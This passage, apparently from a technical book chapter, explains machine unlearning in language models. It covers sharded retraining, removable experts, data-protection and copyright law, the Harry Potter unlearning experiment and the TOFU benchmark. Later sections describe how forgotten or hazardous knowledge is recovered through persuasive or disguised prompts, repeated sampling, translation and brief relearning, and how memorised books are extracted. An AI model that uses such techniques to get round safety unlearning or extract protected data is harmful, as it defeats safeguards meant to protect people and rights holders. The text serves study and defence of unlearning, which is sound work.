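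Full retraining meets this definition automatically. Deleting a record from storage does not, because the company still has the old model, A(D), with every weight unchanged. Deletion guarantees only that the next model will not learn from that record.

Exact unlearning is easy for some simple models. Suppose a program predicts that the next customer will spend the average of what earlier customers spent. If three customers spent 10, 20 and 60, it predicts 30. A company that keeps the total (90) and the count (3) can remove the third customer by subtracting 60 from the total and 1 from the count. The new prediction is 30 / 2 = 15, the same as if the program had never used that customer's data.

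Subtraction fails in a neural network because each training step starts from the weights that the previous steps produced. If a person's record was the fifth example, then without it the weights at the sixth step would have been slightly different, so that step's gradient would have been different too, and so on through millions of steps. Subtracting a saved copy of the fifth step would leave the record's influence on every later step, including those for unrelated examples.

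An inspector also cannot confirm exact unlearning by looking at the finished weights. Anvith Thudi and colleagues showed in 2022 that training on different data can lead to practically the same weights. A company that trained a model on a person's record could therefore point to a training run that omits the record but produces practically the same model. Whether unlearning is exact depends on the procedure, so an inspector has to check how the company made the model.

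Before retraining, the developer has to find the person's records. The Data Protection Commission's *Record of Amicable Resolution* (2025) covers another complaint, from a person in the Netherlands who had asked OpenAI for a copy of their data. OpenAI explained that its training data has no index by person. It could search for a specific identifier such as an email address, but that would not find every mention of someone. It found no instance of this person's address and promised to filter their verified data out of future training runs, though the promise did not cover models it had already trained.

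### Training many small models instead of one

In 2021, Lucas Bourtoule and colleagues proposed a way to get exact unlearning for less than the price of full retraining. They called it SISA, for sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated. Programmers have to set it up before training starts:

1. A program splits the records at random into S groups, called shards.
2. It trains a separate model on each shard. No model ever learns from another model's shard.
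3. Within a shard, it adds the data in R slices. It trains on the first slice and saves a checkpoint (a copy of the weights), then trains on the first two slices and saves another, and so on.
4. To answer a question, all S models vote.

When someone asks for a deletion, the program finds the shard that holds the record and retrains that shard's model without it, starting from the last checkpoint before the record's slice. The other models were not trained on the record, so they don't need to change. With 20 shards, one deletion means retraining at most 5 per cent of the system.

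Slicing saves a little more. With four slices, the stages of training cover one, two, three and four slices, or ten slices' worth of work in total. If the deleted record is in the last slice, the program repeats only the final stage, which costs 4. If it is in the third slice, the cost is 4 + 3 = 7, and for the second and first it is 9 and 10. The average is 7.5, or 75 per cent of the work for that shard. In general, the average share is

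(2R + 1) / 3R

which gets closer to two thirds as R grows but never falls below it. Records in early slices are expensive to delete, and no number of checkpoints changes that.

The savings shrink quickly when requests arrive in batches. For K deletions spread at random, the expected share of shards that contain at least one of them is

1 − (1 − 1/S)^K

With 20 shards and 60 deletions, this is 1 − 0.95^60, or about 95 per cent. Handling the requests one by one would take even more computation, since 60 retrainings at 5 per cent each add up to three times the original training.

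Bourtoule and colleagues measured the savings on three datasets, each time deleting about 0.003 per cent of the records:

| Dataset | Records deleted | Shards affected, if there are 20 | Measured speed-up over full retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase (shopping histories) | 8 | 34% | 4.63 times |
| SVHN (photographs of house numbers) | 18 | 60% | 2.45 times |
| ImageNet (photographs of objects) | 39 | 86% | 1.36 times |

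The third column comes from the formula. Sharding alone would give speed-ups of about 3, 1.7 and 1.2, so slicing probably accounts for most of the remaining speed-up.

Each model is trained on only a fraction of the data, which lowers accuracy. On the two simpler tasks, accuracy fell only slightly with up to 20 shards and noticeably more beyond that. ImageNet was harder, because a twentieth of the data leaves few photographs of each kind of object. To limit the drop there, the researchers used transfer learning, starting from a model already trained on other data. The guarantee then covers only the later training, so it doesn't help someone whose photograph is in the earlier data.

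The guarantee also depends on why people ask for deletion. In 2021, Varun Gupta and colleagues showed that it can fail if people decide after seeing what the published models do. Suppose everyone whom one model handles badly asks for their data to be deleted. The pattern of gaps in that model's shard then depends on the deleted records, so the remaining data, and any model trained on them, still contain information about those people. Real requests are often prompted by a model's behavior, as when Schrems complained because of what ChatGPT had said about him.

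### Why large language models rarely use SISA

Based on DeepSeek-V3's training cost, retraining one shard in 20 would cost roughly $270,000. A developer could afford that if a batch of deletion requests came once a year and affected only one shard, but the approach has other difficulties.

With 20 shards, each model would train on 740 billion tokens instead of 14.8 trillion. An image classifier can lose some data and still sort most pictures correctly, but much of a language model's knowledge consists of facts that appear only a few times in its training text. Having the models vote does not help much if only one of the 20 was trained on a given fact. All 20 models would also have to run for every token, so if each were as big as the single model they replaced, every answer would take 20 times as much computation.

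Deleting everything about a person is also harder than deleting a single customer's record. A customer's shopping history sits in one shard, while a public figure may appear on thousands of web pages that have been randomly assigned to different shards. By the formula above, someone mentioned on just 60 pages already appears in about 95 per cent of the shards, so a single deletion request could mean retraining nearly the whole model. Grouping the pages by person would avoid this, but it requires the index that OpenAI told the Irish regulator it does not have, and many pages mention several people.

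SISA suits a model trained on customer accounts much better than one trained on the web.

### Models with removable parts

Later designs still train parts in isolation but share most of the model, so each part doesn't have to learn a language from scratch. In 2025, Weijia Shi and colleagues at the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit research laboratory in Seattle, built one called FlexOlmo. Like DeepSeek-V3, it has experts, but each learns from a different organisation's data. The researchers first trained a public model on openly available text. Each data owner then takes a copy, keeps the public part frozen, and trains a new expert alongside it on their own text. The owners do not need to share their text with one another or train at the same time.

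The router that chooses among experts is usually the obstacle, because it normally learns from all the data at once. In FlexOlmo, each expert i comes with its own list of numbers rᵢ, and the router scores it for a token with activations x as

rᵢ · x

Removing a data owner means deleting that owner's expert and its list. No other expert's weights depend on the owner's text, so the remaining model is the one the other owners would have built without it.

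The full version of FlexOlmo had 37 billion weights. Across 31 tests it did about 41 per cent better, in relative terms, than the public model alone, and about 10 per cent better than earlier ways of merging separately trained models. When the researchers removed the expert trained on news, the model got worse at news and stayed nearly the same at unrelated tasks. This is a far better result for language than taking a vote among 20 models that each had too little training data. But FlexOlmo can only remove a whole collection at once. A newspaper can withdraw its archive immediately, but a person mentioned in that archive must wait for someone to retrain the news expert. Nobody can withdraw data from the underlying public model.

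Somnath Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues (2025) developed S3T, a method for deleting single records from fine-tuning data. It trains small adapters in sequence, one per slice of data. Deleting a record switches off the adapter for its slice and all those trained after it, with no immediate retraining. If the slices were trained in the order A, B, C, D, deleting a record from A disables every adapter, but in a second copy trained in the order B, C, D, A, it disables only the last one. Keeping several copies trained in different orders therefore allows many more deletions before anyone has to retrain. The method requires extra training at the start, and its guarantee again does not cover the pretrained model.

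A third design gives up exact deletion. Igor Shilov, Alex Cloud and colleagues, in work with Anthropic published in December 2025, marked some of a model's weights before training to hold an unwanted subject. When a training example was about that subject, only the marked weights could change. After training, the researchers set the marked weights to zero. They tested this on a small model trained on Wikipedia, with biology as the subject to remove. Recovering the biology by fine-tuning took seven times as many steps as it did after RMU, the method that disrupts a finished model's activations. The approach tolerates some mislabelled text, which is useful because no one can label a whole web crawl perfectly. However, developers must know before training what someone will want removed. They can realistically do this for dangerous biology, but not for a person who has not yet asked for their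 data to be deleted.

### What privacy law requires

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) lets people have inaccurate data about them corrected (Article 16). It also lets them have their data erased on certain grounds, such as when they have withdrawn consent or the company had no lawful basis for using the data (Article 17). There are exceptions, including one for freedom of expression. A company normally has one month to respond, or three in complicated cases. Pretraining DeepSeek-V3 took nearly two months, so a developer who fully retrained such a model for each request would miss the one-month deadline.

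Neither article mentions trained models, and regulators have disagreed about whether the rights apply to them. In July 2024 the data protection authority in Hamburg argued that a large language model contains no personal data, because it stores fragments of words and the mathematical relations between them. On that view, people could demand changes to a chatbot's answers but not to the model's weights.

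The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, took a stricter line in December 2024. It said that authorities must judge each model separately. A model counts as anonymous only if it is very unlikely that someone could extract training data about individuals from it, or that ordinary questions would bring such data out, taking into account all the means that someone might reasonably use. If a developer trained a model on unlawfully processed data, an authority can order the developer to erase that data. Where that isn't possible, it can order the developer to erase the whole dataset or the model itself, if this is proportionate.

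The Board's test is based on a model's output, which makes it easier to apply than a test based on what the weights mean. But it doesn't suit Schrems's case well. If ChatGPT invented his date of birth, nobody could extract the date as training data, and Jansen notes that lawyers still have to settle whether an invented statement about a real person counts as personal data.

American regulators have gone further in practice, requiring companies to delete entire models. In 2021 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) settled with Everalbum, a photo storage company that had used customers' pictures to develop face recognition and kept the pictures of people who had closed their accounts. Everalbum had to delete the pictures and the models it had built with them. The FTC reached similar settlements in 2022 with WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, over data collected from children, and in 2023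 with the pharmacy chain Rite Aid over face recognition in its shops. Deleting the entire model avoids the technical problem of removing one person's data from its weights. These companies could survive the loss of a fairly specialised model, but a similar order against the developer of a leading language model would destroy something that cost hundreds of millions of dollars, perhaps because of a small part of its data.

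### Do the weights contain copies?

Copyright courts have had to decide more directly what a model's weights contain, and in November 2025 two of them reached opposite answers a week apart.

In London, the photo agency Getty Images sued Stability AI, the company behind the image generator Stable Diffusion. Getty accepted that there was no evidence of training in Britain and dropped that part of its claim. Hogan Lovells' *Getty Images (US) Inc v. Stability AI Ltd (High Court)* explains that the court still had to decide whether the company had imported or dealt in an "infringing copy", namely the model. The judge ruled that it had not. In a passage that the European Audiovisual Observatory quotes, the judge found that the weights do not store the photographs but are "purely the product of the patterns and features which they have learnt".

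GEMA, which collects royalties for songwriters, sued OpenAI in Munich over song lyrics and won. *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA’s claim against OpenAI* (Meese, 2025) reports that the court held memorised lyrics to be a reproduction both inside the model and when the model writes them out. According to Hogan Lovells, it was irrelevant that the model held the lyrics as probability values rather than plain text.

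The same Munich court ruled against Suno, a company that generates music, in July 2026. According to Conventus Law, Suno argued that its weights could not hold even 1 per cent of the training data, and blamed any resemblance on GEMA, which had entered full lyrics in 338 prompts. The judges were not persuaded and compared the model to a JPEG image or an MP3 file, which also discard part of the original, according to The Freelance's *German court finds ‘AI’ outfit liable for copyright* (2026).

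Suno's arithmetic may well be right, but it concerns the average work. Stable Diffusion has about a billion weights and learned from about two billion images, so it cannot hold them all. Yet when Nicholas Carlini and colleagues tested it in 2023 on the captions of the 350,000 images that occurred most often in its training data, it reproduced about a hundred of the images almost exactly. A model can therefore keep almost nothing of most works, which fits the British judge's description, and almost everything of a few, which fits the German court's.

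Even for one work, the answer is a matter of degree. Suppose a model gives each correct next token of a 50-token verse a probability of 99 per cent. It will then write the whole verse 0.99^50, or about 61 per cent, of the time. At 90 per cent per token, that falls to about one time in 200. Lemley and Cooper (2026), in *Probabilistic “Copies” in Generative AI Models*, expect American courts to find a copy in a model only if it is straightforward to get the work out. They call this unsatisfying as policy but the likeliest result under current law. (Lemley has represented AI companies in some of the American cases, though he had no clients at the time of writing.)

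None of this is final. When the Suno ruling came out, it was not yet binding, and OpenAI's appeal was still pending (*KI-Urteil*, 2026). The Court of Appeal was due to hear Getty's case in November 2026 (Pinsent Masons, *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions*). Getty now argues that an "infringing copy" need not involve an actual copy (Tobitt, 2025), so it could win without any judge deciding that the weights contain its photographs. The European Union's highest court may not settle the matter soon. In that court's first case about generative AI, Advocate General Szpunar advised the judges not to answer the questions about training, because nothing showed that Google had trained its models on the articles in dispute (*Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar*, 2026).

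If the Munich court's view stands, developers will have a duty they cannot easily carry out. The court accepted that training data are hard to remove from a finished model but still held the provider responsible, and Bird & Bird's *Landmark ruling of the Munich Regional Court (GEMA v OpenAI)* suggests filters, licences, and retraining for future versions. A filter would stop the lyrics from appearing in the output but would not remove the copy that the court found in the weights, and the order also forbids OpenAI to store the lyrics on infrastructure in Germany. OpenAI could pay for a licence, run the model in another country, or retrain without the songs. It could also try to make the finished model forget them, which takes far less computation than retraining but lacks the guarantee of exact unlearning.

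## Making a language model forget Harry Potter

A developer who cannot afford to retrain a model can use approximate unlearning, which means training the finished model a little further until it behaves as though it had never seen the unwanted text. The best-known attempt is *Who's Harry Potter?* (Eldan and Russinovich, 2023), in which two Microsoft researchers tried to remove J.K. Rowling's novels from a version of Meta's Llama 2 with 7 billion weights. The attempt took about one GPU-hour, compared with the more than 184,000 that Meta had spent on pretraining the model.

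### Finding something else to say

Eldan and Russinovich found that running training in reverse, so that it raises a model's error on a text instead of lowering it, worked badly for removing novels. Most of the words in a novel are predictable from a general knowledge of English. If Harry introduces himself with "My name is Harry", reversed training mostly damages what the model has learned about the phrase "my name is". It also doesn't teach the model what to predict instead. For the names of Harry Potter's two best friends, the original model gave almost all the probability to "Ron" or "Hermione", and lowering the probability of "Ron" just moves "Hermione" to the top.

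They trained the real model to predict what a model that had never seen the books would have predicted at each point in them. No such model was available, so they estimated its predictions in two ways and combined the results.

For one estimate, they trained a copy of the model further on the books, until it completed even a neutral phrase like "His best friends were" with Ron and Hermione. A language model gives every possible token a score before it converts the scores into probabilities, and a token whose score rose in this reinforced copy probably has something to do with the books. If v is the list of scores, then

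v_generic = v_original − α × ReLU(v_reinforced − v_original)

with α set to 5. Suppose "Ron" scores 10 in the original model and 11 in the reinforced copy. Its generic score is 10 − 5 × 1 = 5, so an ordinary word that scores 7 in both models overtakes it. But if the original model already favours "Ron" so strongly that extra training only raises the score to 10.2, the generic score is 9 and "Ron" still wins. This was a common problem with the main characters. Used alone, the method failed on basic questions about them.

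The other estimate relied on replacement words. GPT-4 went through passages from the books and listed about 1,500 names and phrases peculiar to them, each with a generic substitute. Hogwarts became "Mystic Academy", Quidditch became "Skyball" and Harry became "Jon". Eldan and Russinovich used a program to put the substitutes into the text and run the original model on it. The name "Jon" doesn't suggest Hogwarts, so the model's predictions came closer to those of a model that had not been trained on the books. They then trained the model to make the same predictions on the original text.

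The researchers wanted to break the links between Harry and the rest of his world. Simply renaming him inside the model would have left the whole story in the weights under another name. The replacements would also have taught the model to continue "Harry went up to him and said, 'Hi, my name is" with "Jon", so the researchers left repeated names out of the training.

### What the model lost and what it kept

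After 120 training steps, the probability of "magic" following "Harry Potter studies" dropped from 22 per cent to zero. The model described Harry Potter as a British actor, writer and director, and gave him a talking cat and a dragon as best friends. On 300 prompts about the books, the model's familiarity score fell from 0.290 to 0.007. Scores on seven standard tests of general ability fell by 0.6 to 2.6 percentage points.

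Some of these answers go beyond forgetting the novels. A model retrained without the novels would still have learned who Harry Potter is from reviews, news and Wikipedia, and would be unlikely to call him an actor. Eldan and Russinovich had added a million tokens of invented discussions and encyclopedia-style entries to the 2.1 million tokens of the books, so they were removing more than the novels. They acknowledged that the model might lose harmless material about the books and suggested teaching it that material again afterwards.

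They also found a few leaks, such as "Hogwarts" still appearing in a list of fictional schools. Their own tests could easily have missed others, so they released the model and invited people to look for more.

Tests found that the model retained plenty of information about Harry Potter. *The Boy Who Survived* (2024) reports that fewer than a dozen trials produced repeated mentions of him. In one, the model correctly traced the word "muggle" to the series but named Terry Pratchett as the author. *Rethinking LLM Memorization through the Lens of Adversarial Compression* (2024) found that the model readily gave facts about Harry Potter in Russian. The most thorough tests were in *Eight Methods to Evaluate Robust Unlearning in LLMs* (2024). The forgetting held up well on the familiarity score, but the model answered questions about the books about as well as the original did. It had also lost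 some knowledge of related subjects. The training had changed what the model usually wrote about Harry Potter much more than its ability to answer questions about him.

### Some models hold the whole book

Llama 2 with 7 billion weights was a fairly easy case, because small models memorise much less text than large ones. In *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025) measured how much of 200 books each of 14 models could reproduce word for word. They took overlapping 100-token passages from each book and calculated the probability that a model, given the first 50 tokens, would continue with exactly the next 50. They counted a passage as memorised if this probability was at least 0.1 per cent.

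Chance alone comes nowhere near that threshold. In a novel published after the models were trained, no passage reached a probability of even one in a quadrillion, apart from the copyright notice and popular quotations. By this standard, Llama 3.1 with 70 billion weights had memorised about 96 per cent of the first Harry Potter book. The table shows the percentage of the book that counts as memorised under stricter standards.

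| Model | Probability at least 1% | At least 10% | At least 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 90.9 | 75.4 | 43.3 |
| Llama 1 65B | 25.5 | 15.0 | 4.4 |
| Pythia 12B | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

All three models had trained on the same collection of pirated books, so a book's presence in the training data does not by itself determine how much of it a model memorises. The researchers also got Llama 3.1 70B to write out a near-exact copy of the whole 304-page book, starting from its first few words. Lemley and Cooper later rightly called this an extreme instance, since the same model had memorised only about 0.6 per cent of passages drawn at random from the collection, and almost nothing of *Sandman Slim*, a novel whose author was suing Meta.

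Popular books are therefore the hardest to remove and the most likely to cause a dispute. Their text also appears outside copies of the books. The seven largest models had all memorised the same two passages of Toni Morrison's *Beloved*, which many websites quote. A developer could delete every copy of the novel from the training data and still get a model that reproduces those passages.

### Three kinds of unlearning objective

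Most later methods also fine-tune the model, but they differ in what the training minimises. The simplest is gradient ascent, the reversed training that Eldan and Russinovich had rejected. If π(x) is the probability that the model gives to a text x, training minimises the average of

log π(x)

over the texts to be forgotten. The difficulty is in how the size of the push changes. For a single token with probability p, the push on its score is proportional to 1 − p. At a probability of 99 per cent this is 0.01, and at 1 per cent it is 0.99. Gradient ascent therefore starts slowly on whatever the model has learned best and pushes hardest once the answer has already gone. Nothing tells it to stop, because the logarithm of a probability can fall forever, and the weights it keeps moving also serve other purposes.

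Negative preference optimization (NPO) adds a brake. It comes from a way of training assistants on pairs of answers, one that people preferred and one that they rejected, except that here every answer is a rejected one. The loss, which Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, give in a slightly different form, is the average of

(2/β) × log(1 + r^β), where r = π(x) / π₀(x)

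Here π₀(x) is the text's probability before unlearning, and β controls how quickly the updates shrink as that probability falls. NPO's gradient is the gradient-ascent gradient multiplied by 2r^β / (1 + r^β). With β = 1, this factor is 1 at the start, 0.18 when the probability has fallen to a tenth of its original value, and 0.02 at a hundredth. A variant called SimNPO drops the comparison to the original model. Another, AltPO, also rewards the model for a plausible different answer, which serves the same purpose as Eldan and Russinovich's replacement words.

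RMU, the method that earlier served as a rival to PISCES, ignores the model's answers and scrambles its activations. It picks a random direction u and minimises the average of

‖h − c × u‖²

where h is the list of activations for a token in the unwanted text, and c sets how far to push. When the text is about the unwanted subject, later layers then receive something close to noise.

### Deciding what to keep

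None of these formulas mentions anything the model should remember. In the network with two weights, the step that spared the old answer required the old input, and unlearning has the same need. Developers therefore add a second set of texts, the retain set, and a term that penalises changes on it. With gradient ascent, the combined loss can be as simple as

L = −L_forget + L_retain

where each L on the right is the model's ordinary error on that set. RMU penalises any movement of the activations on the retain set. Eldan and Russinovich managed without a separate one, probably because most of the words in their training text were ordinary English with ordinary predictions, which held the rest of the model roughly in place.

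The most useful texts in a retain set are closely related to the material being removed, but it is hard to say where that material ends. It is unclear whether a model that must forget the Harry Potter books should still know who wrote them, know that people call an outsider a "muggle", or be able to list British boarding-school stories. When a model must forget a private person, the same problem arises with their relatives, employers and home towns. Including these related facts in the retain set preserves clues to what was forgotten, but leaving them out risks damaging the model's knowledge of them.

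Ordinary tests can miss this damage. In *Probing Hidden Knowledge Holes in Unlearned LLMs*, Ko, Just and colleagues (2025) wrote a program that searches for harmless questions an unlearned model can no longer answer. In the worst case, they report, the unlearned model gave irrelevant or nonsensical replies to 98.7 per cent of the generated questions, which the original model could answer. Because the program searched for weak spots, this figure doesn't measure how much the model had lost overall, but it does show that a good score on a standard benchmark is poor evidence that the damage is small.

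### Authors who never existed

To judge whether a model has forgotten something, researchers would ideally compare it with a model that never learned it. For Harry Potter, this would require another pretraining run. *TOFU* (Maini, Feng and colleagues, 2024) avoids that by using invented facts. GPT-4 wrote profiles of 200 fictitious authors, with 20 questions and answers about each. The researchers fine-tuned one copy of a model on all 200 authors and another on all except those to be forgotten. Unlearning starts from the first copy and should produce a model that behaves like the second.

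Comparing the two needs care, because a model can stop giving an answer and still find it more likely than the alternatives. TOFU therefore calculates a truth ratio for each question:

R = average probability of several wrong answers / probability of the right answer, reworded

with an adjustment for the length of each answer. The rewording matters because training may have raised the probability of one particular phrasing. If the wrong answers average 0.1 and the right one gets 0.4, R is 0.25, and the model clearly favours the truth. A model that never learned the fact should give values nearer 1, though the right answer may happen to sound more or less plausible than the wrong ones.

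The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test then compares the unlearned model's ratios with those of the model that never saw the authors. For every possible value, it finds the share of each model's ratios that fall below that value, and it takes the largest gap between the two shares. The p-value is the chance of a gap at least that large if both sets of ratios came from the same distribution. TOFU calls this p-value forget quality. A score near 1 is good, and a score below 0.05 means the test detects a difference between the models.

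Maini and colleagues tried to remove two authors with four simple methods, and none scored above 0.05. When they tried to remove ten, some models scored well but were no longer very useful. One answered a question about a novelist's plans with a phrase that ended "running running running". As a model lost the chosen authors, its answers about the other fictitious authors got much worse, its answers about real authors got somewhat worse, and its answers about general facts hardly changed. Methods with a retain set did better than those without.

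Forget quality also has a weakness, because a high p-value means only that the test found no difference. When two authors are removed, the test has only 40 questions to compare, so the largest gap has to reach about 30 percentage points before the score falls below 0.05. With twenty authors and 400 questions, about 10 points is enough. The authors are also easier to isolate than real people, because a model learns about them only in a short fine-tuning stage, whereas it may have learned about a real person from many pages during pretraining.

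### High scores and high recovery

Later methods scored far better on this test. On 30 November, Microsoft Research's *Forgotten, or just hidden?* (2026) presented a study with the University of Massachusetts Amherst of how reliable those scores are. In *Can LLMs Truly Forget?*, Gupta, Surisetty and colleagues (2026) taught the TOFU authors to Llama-3.2-3B, a model with about 3 billion weights, and then applied six unlearning methods. NPO, SimNPO and AltPO scored between 0.919 and 0.999 for forget quality, whether removing two, ten or twenty authors. RMU scored lower and less consistently, from 0.466 to 0.765. The other two methods add instructions or learned input to the prompt without changing the weights, and their scores fell almost to zero with twenty authors.

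The researchers then tried to extract the forgotten facts from the four fine-tuned models using eight kinds of persuasive or disguised question. They did this only for the smallest task, which had 40 questions about two authors. Another model judged whether each reply revealed the answer.

| Method | Forget quality | Facts recovered |
|---|---|---|
| No unlearning | – | 87.5% |
| NPO | 0.919 | 72.8% |
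| SimNPO | 0.999 | 74.7% |
| AltPO | 0.919 | 75.3% |
| RMU | 0.765 | 84.3% |

The method with a nearly perfect forget quality score still let the model reveal almost as much as it would have with no unlearning. Small samples cannot fully explain the high scores, since they stayed high with 400 questions. A likelier reason is that forget quality is measured only on plainly worded questions, and fine-tuning had changed the model's behaviour mainly on those.

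The recovery rates are probably too high, though. A reply counted as a leak if the judge scored it above 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1. A person checked ten replies and found that the judge was right on seven. In one of the errors, the judge gave 0.739 to a reply that had invented both parents' occupations. Some facts, such as an author's gender, are also easy to guess, so a model not trained on the authors would still score above zero. The study doesn't report a score for such a model, although TOFU relies on that comparison. The results show that unlearning made little difference under pressure, but they don't show how much of the 72.8 per cent came from memory.

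Translation was far less effective here than with Harry Potter. Plain questions in seven other languages recovered the answer only 2.95 per cent of the time. The researchers scored these answers by word overlap instead of using the judge. This method may have missed correct answers in other scripts, since the rate was 10 per cent in German and zero in Arabic, Hindi and Japanese.

Facts can also leak without any disguise. Many tests look only at a model's single most likely answer, but chatbots usually choose among likely tokens at random. *Leak@k*, a paper from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, reports that almost all existing methods leak when a model answers the same question repeatedly. The arithmetic is unforgiving. If the forgotten answer has a 2 per cent chance of appearing each time, the chance that it appears at least once in 100 attempts is

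1 − 0.98^100

or about 87 per cent. A popular chatbot may get the same question many more times than that.

### Forgotten facts return with a little training

Anyone who has a model's weights can also train it further. Relearning tests measure how quickly this training brings back forgotten material, much as the savings measure did for the addition network in 1989. In 2024, Aghyad Deeb and Fabien Roger designed a strict version in which the extra training included none of the facts they later tested and gave as little help as possible in guessing them. This training still restored at least 88 per cent of the original accuracy for every unlearning method they tried, provided that the model had learned the facts in pretraining and that unlearning had left its other abilities largely intact.

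This is stronger evidence than Microsoft's, because a model cannot relearn a fact from text that neither states nor implies it. *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* (2025) argues that some other relearning tests put a good deal of new information into the model and may teach it the answers again.

Xiao and colleagues note that fine-tuning an unlearned model for a harmless, unrelated purpose can also bring back the old knowledge. A company that removes a person's data and later trains the model to write better summaries might restore the data without noticing.

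### Why they return, and two defences

Xiao and colleagues looked for the cause in the model's activations. As in the work of Ren and colleagues on editing, they found the directions in which a layer's activations vary most and least. Unlearning mostly changed the few directions with the most variation, and relearning reversed over 90 per cent of the change in many of them. They derived an approximate formula for the share of the change that relearning undoes in a given direction:

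recovery ≈ 1 − e^(−c × σ² × T)

where σ² is the variance of the activations in that direction, T is the number of relearning steps and c is a constant. If c × σ² × T is 3 for a strong direction, relearning reverses 95 per cent of the change. In a direction with a hundredth of the variance, it reverses only 3 per cent.

Their defence removes the strong directions from the calculation, so unlearning has to use the weak ones. They tested it on Llama 3.1 with 8 billion weights, using multiple-choice questions about hazardous cybersecurity knowledge. The original model answered 57.6 per cent correctly, compared with 25 per cent for random guessing. Ordinary RMU lowered the score to 28.7 per cent, but relearning raised it to 54.6. The best combination of methods lowered it to 25.9 per cent, and relearning raised it only to 31.6, with almost no loss of general knowledge.

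Most of that improvement, however, came from an older technique that filters the strong directions out of each weight change. Without the new defence, that technique had already lowered the score after relearning to 37.2. Adding the new defence to RMU alone lowered the score by less than one point, to 53.9, though it helped much more alongside the older technique. The formula also implies that a hundred times more training would reverse the changes in the weak directions too. Xiao and colleagues argue separately that these changes would remain hard to undo, but their experiments tested only limited relearning.

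Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, offer a different explanation of why forgotten facts return. In tests on the TOFU authors, the form of the sentences in the new training text mattered more than their subject, which earlier researchers had thought was the cause. Text about the forgotten authors often restored little, while similarly built sentences about other people quickly brought the forgotten names back. In a test based on Harry Potter, meaningless filler text restored forgotten material about as well as text about Harry did. This suggests that unlearning had taught the models to avoid answering a certain kind of sentence, and that training on more sentences of that kind undid this.

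If so, the forget set should state each fact in many different forms, much as Ovadia and colleagues had to paraphrase new facts before a model could use them. When Yoon and colleagues reworded their forget set this way, the models forgot faster, recovered less and kept more of their other abilities. The two explanations are compatible, since the strong directions may well carry the form of a sentence more than its particular content, but neither paper establishes this.

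*LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (Shankar, Bhardwaj and colleagues, 2026) reviews the research up to mid-2026 and concludes that no family of methods it covers produces a model equivalent to one retrained without the data. It distinguishes between suppressing an answer, weakening its traces in the activations and truly forgetting it. Suppression may be enough to stop a chatbot from reciting lyrics to ordinary users, but it is not enough for dangerous knowledge in a model whose weights anyone can download.

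### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

For that case, some developers would rather the model never learned the material. In 2025, Kyle O'Brien and colleagues pretrained models with 6.9 billion weights after automatically filtering out text related to dangerous biology. When they then tried to teach the models the subject, the filtered models resisted more than ten times as much training as models given existing safeguards after pretraining, and their other abilities did not noticeably suffer. The difference in resistance is what one would expect if unlearning leaves most of the old knowledge in place, because an unlearned model then only has to recover the subject, while a filtered model has to learn it from the beginning.

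Filtering took less than 1 per cent of the computation used for training, which would be at most about $53,000 on DeepSeek-V3's pretraining budget. It is much more expensive for a developer who already has a model, because they must pretrain again to benefit from it. A filter also discards some harmless science, which a developer cannot easily put back if the filter later proves too strict. O'Brien and colleagues found that their filtered models could still use dangerous information supplied in a document or through a search tool, so they recommended combining filtering with other safeguards.

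A filter can also miss dangerous documents. The model then trains on them like any others, and the knowledge can end up anywhere in the weights. The method of Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, which confines an unwanted subject to marked weights during training, is less affected by such mistakes. Once those weights have begun to specialise in biology, for example, they also become active on unlabelled biology text, so much of what the model learns from that text is stored there too. In their tests with imperfect labels, deleting the marked weights gave a better trade-off between removing unwanted knowledge and keeping the rest than filtering did.

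This approach also yields both a complete model and a reduced one from a single training run, whereas a developer who uses filtering has to choose between them. A company could offer the complete model to vetted biologists and release the reduced one to everybody. Only the reduced model's weights would be public, so anyone trying to recover the biology would lack the weights that held most of it.
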